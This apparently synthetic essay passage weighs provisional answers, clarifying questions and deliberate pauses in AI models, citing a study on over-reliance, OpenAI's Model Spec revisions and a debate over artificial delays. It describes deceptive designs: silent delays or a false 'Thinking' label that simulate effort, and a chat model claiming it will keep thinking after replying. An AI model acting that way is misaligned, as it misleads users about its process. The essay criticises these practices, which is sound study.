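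In the example, suppose further work on 100 questions would turn 18 wrong answers into right ones and 3 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70% to 85%. A user who acts on the provisional answers avoids the delay but has to change course 21 times. If each change takes 2 points off her score, a provisional answer is worth $7 - 0.21 \times 2 \approx 6.6$ points on average. If she can't reverse her first step, the correction comes too late and the provisional answer is worth 4 points, the same as any other immediate answer.

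The table assumes that waiting costs 1 point when there is little urgency and 5 when the matter is urgent.

| | Answer at once | Provisional answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little urgency, easy to reverse | 4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Urgent, easy to reverse | 4 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Little urgency, irreversible | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Urgent, irreversible | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A provisional answer is best whenever the user can easily change course, and its advantage over waiting is largest when the matter is urgent. Before an irreversible step, the user should wait if there is time.

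A provisional answer has an advantage only if someone corrects it later. An agent that is still running can make the correction itself, but an ordinary chat model has to give the user something to check.

Most decisions include some steps that carry little risk and others that are hard to undo. The woman with the job offer loses little by asking the smaller company what its health plan costs, but she may not be able to take back her resignation. An assistant can advise her to ask about the plan now and not to resign until she has the answer.

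### What a clarifying question does

Asking a question is better when the user has the missing information. If she is equally likely to want more money or more free evenings, the assistant's advice is worth 0 points on average without asking. It is worth 10 points, minus the effort of replying, if the assistant asks and her reply settles the matter.

But asking a question also affects how carefully people read the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation took their answers into account.

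Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether participants wanted to install it themselves. The researchers planted an error in two of every three recommendations. For example, they might recommend a lock that suited someone who wanted to install it but took two weeks to arrive. They had prepared all the text in advance, so both groups saw errors equally often.

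| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood them, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

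Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 points for flawed ones, so the questions hardly helped people tell the two apart. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the recommendations suited people better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. But participants also checked the recommendations less carefully.

The additional errors they accepted were mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, but 43% of those with an error in the part it hadn't asked about. Once they had discussed installation with the assistant, they may have considered it settled. The paragraph on installation also matched their stated preference, which could have made its error easier to miss. The experiment can't separate these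 explanations.

Participants rated the extra effort from the questions as low (2.8 out of 7). They tended to agree that being asked made them trust the final answer more (5.3 out of 7), but their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's.

A real assistant should make fewer errors after asking a question, which this experiment couldn't show. Judging roughly from the acceptance rates ($0.39/0.52 = 0.75$), questions would have to eliminate a quarter of the flawed answers, for example by lowering the error rate from 20% to 15%, just to keep users from accepting more of them than before. This assumes that people would be equally careful when errors were rarer and when the decision had consequences for them.

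An assistant should therefore ask only questions whose answers could change its advice, and then recheck the parts it asked about. Zheng and colleagues recommend such checks, and suggest showing users which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions depend on assumptions. If the woman says she cares most about pay, the assistant still needs to check that the new job's start date allows for the notice period in her contract.

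### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The rules describe what the company wants, so they aren't evidence of what its models do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which included "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both were guidelines, which carry less weight in the Spec than a user-level rule such as "Do not lie".

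According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. An assistant isn't being clear about its limits if it tells a user it will think overnight when nothing will restart it.

OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

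Human agency is a reason to tell users what is still undecided, so they can choose whether to wait. But the announcement doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers, how long it may deliberate or when it should report progress. The values can also conflict. A user may want a quick answer about a drug dose, while minimizing harm may require a slower check.

### Should an assistant pause on purpose?

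An artificial delay holds back a finished answer, so it can't improve the answer. Under the decision rule, the delay is worthwhile only if it helps the user make a better decision.

Some designers use the term "positive friction" for deliberate slowdowns that encourage people to think before they act. NYU Tandon's article argues that since current AI models take time to answer anyway, designers should consider what the pause could be useful for. Tan and colleagues suggest that a learning app could use the pause to ask, "What would you expect the answer to include?"

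They also suggest that writing tools and research assistants might deliberately slow their replies, because participants found the fastest answers less thoughtful and less useful. This is harder to defend than asking users a question, which gives them something to think about while they wait. Slowing a reply to make it seem more thoughtful only improves their opinion of the product.

The technology writer Mike Elgan opposes artificial delays. In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026), published in his newsletter, *Machine Society*, he argues that Tan's participants came to believe something untrue, and that researchers who discover such a belief should correct it instead of exploiting it. He compares the delays to the drawn-out progress bars that background-check websites use to make a report seem worth paying for. He considers the delays more dangerous in chatbots because many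 people already believe that AI thinks. He recommends making answers as fast as possible.

Elgan is right that the delay misled people, and he mentions Tan and colleagues' warning about undue trust. But he leaves out their advice that designers who use timing to influence how people interpret an answer should let users know about it or control it. Tan and colleagues also warn about "performative deliberation", a deceptive pattern in which hesitation or slow pacing simulates mental effort. Elgan says they want slow responses "to make people trust the answer more", although their study found no significant increase in trust.

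Making every answer as fast as possible would also eliminate useful waits. If a model needs 20 seconds of reasoning to raise its accuracy from 70% to 85%, the user gets a more reliable answer by waiting, and the pause doesn't mislead her.

The evidence that a pause alone makes people reflect is weak, since few participants in Tan and colleagues' study described doing anything useful with the time. The evidence is better for designs that give people a task or direct their attention. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance on AI, although participants liked those designs less. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which coloured highlights on uncertain or disputed claims slowed readers down enough to encourage critical reading. Readers kept skimming if the highlights slowed them too little, and found them a burden if they slowed them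 too much.

Companies that test only user satisfaction have an incentive to keep a hidden delay that improves ratings, even if it doesn't help anyone make better decisions. They may also drop a design that does help, because it can lower ratings. Tan and colleagues add that beginners may be more likely than experts to trust a slow answer too much, and that even a short artificial wait could be risky in healthcare or finance.

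A developer who adds a silent pause because users will mistake it for thinking is relying on that mistake, even if the pause contains no false statement. If the app also displays "Thinking" while it holds back a finished answer, the label is false.

Telling users about the delay removes most of this objection. The app could say, "Your answer is ready. Before you read it, write down which job you would choose and why," and provide a button to skip the step. Disclosure should preserve any benefit that comes from having time to think. It should weaken any that comes from the impression that the software worked harder, but users lose nothing by that. Tan and colleagues didn't test a disclosed delay, and many users might skip the exercise or find it patronizing.

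The column *AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026) proposes a law under which chatbots' humanlike features would be off by default, and users would have to turn on "deception mode" each time they wanted them. It credits the idea to the bioethicist Jesse Gray, who suggested it for therapy chatbots. Under a similar rule for delays, answers would appear as soon as they were ready unless the user had chosen a slower pace. The user's consent would make the delay more honest, but it wouldn't show that the delay was helpful.

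A deliberate pause is easiest to justify just before an irreversible step. Suppose the woman asks an assistant to email her resignation. It could reply, "I've scheduled it to go in ten minutes, and you can cancel it until then." She knows why there is a delay and has time to change her mind.

### What to tell the woman with the job offer

She writes to the assistant on Wednesday, and the smaller company wants an answer by Friday. The table compares what she would learn from six possible replies.

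| Reply | Present view | Open point | Next step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, take it." | Accept | None | None | None |
| "This is a big decision and I need more time to think about it." | None | None | More thinking, supposedly | Not stated |
| "On these figures I would accept, unless the new health plan costs you over $1,000 a month more than your present one. Ask the company for the price today." | Accept | Cost of the health plan | She asks the company | However long the company takes |
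| "Do you care more about the extra pay or about free evenings? For the pay I would accept, and for the evenings I would stay." | Depends on her priority | Her priority | She replies | One message |
| "So far the smaller company pays more. I'm still comparing the share schemes, which should take about two minutes." | Smaller company pays more | Value of the shares | The assistant finishes comparing | About two minutes |
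| "Don't accept yet. I've scheduled a check of your inbox at 6 pm for the price of the health plan, and I'll message you then either way." | Wait | Cost of the health plan | The assistant checks her inbox | Until 6 pm |

"Yes, take it" is enough only if nothing the user could easily find out would change the advice. Asking for more time is the least useful reply, and from an ordinary chat model it also falsely implies that the model will keep thinking after it replies.

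The provisional answer is useful even if she never writes back. The new job pays $13,000 a year more, or about $1,083 a month before tax, so a health plan that costs well over $1,000 more a month would cancel out the raise. If she learns that the difference is $200, she can tell for herself that the raise covers it. Tax would lower the limit, so the assistant should call it a rough figure.

The question about pay and evenings also gives her both conclusions, which works because there are only two. If ten facts were missing, the assistant would do better to ask about the one most likely to change its advice.

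The last two replies are honest only if the assistant is still running or has already scheduled the check. The assistant should include the two-minute estimate only if it has a basis, such as how long similar comparisons have taken.

On Wednesday, the provisional answer is probably the best choice, since she has two days to find out what the health plan costs. If she still doesn't know by Friday afternoon, the assistant could say: "I would accept on pay alone, but the health plan could still cancel out the raise. I'd call the company now, and if nobody can tell you the price, I'd ask for an extension until Monday."
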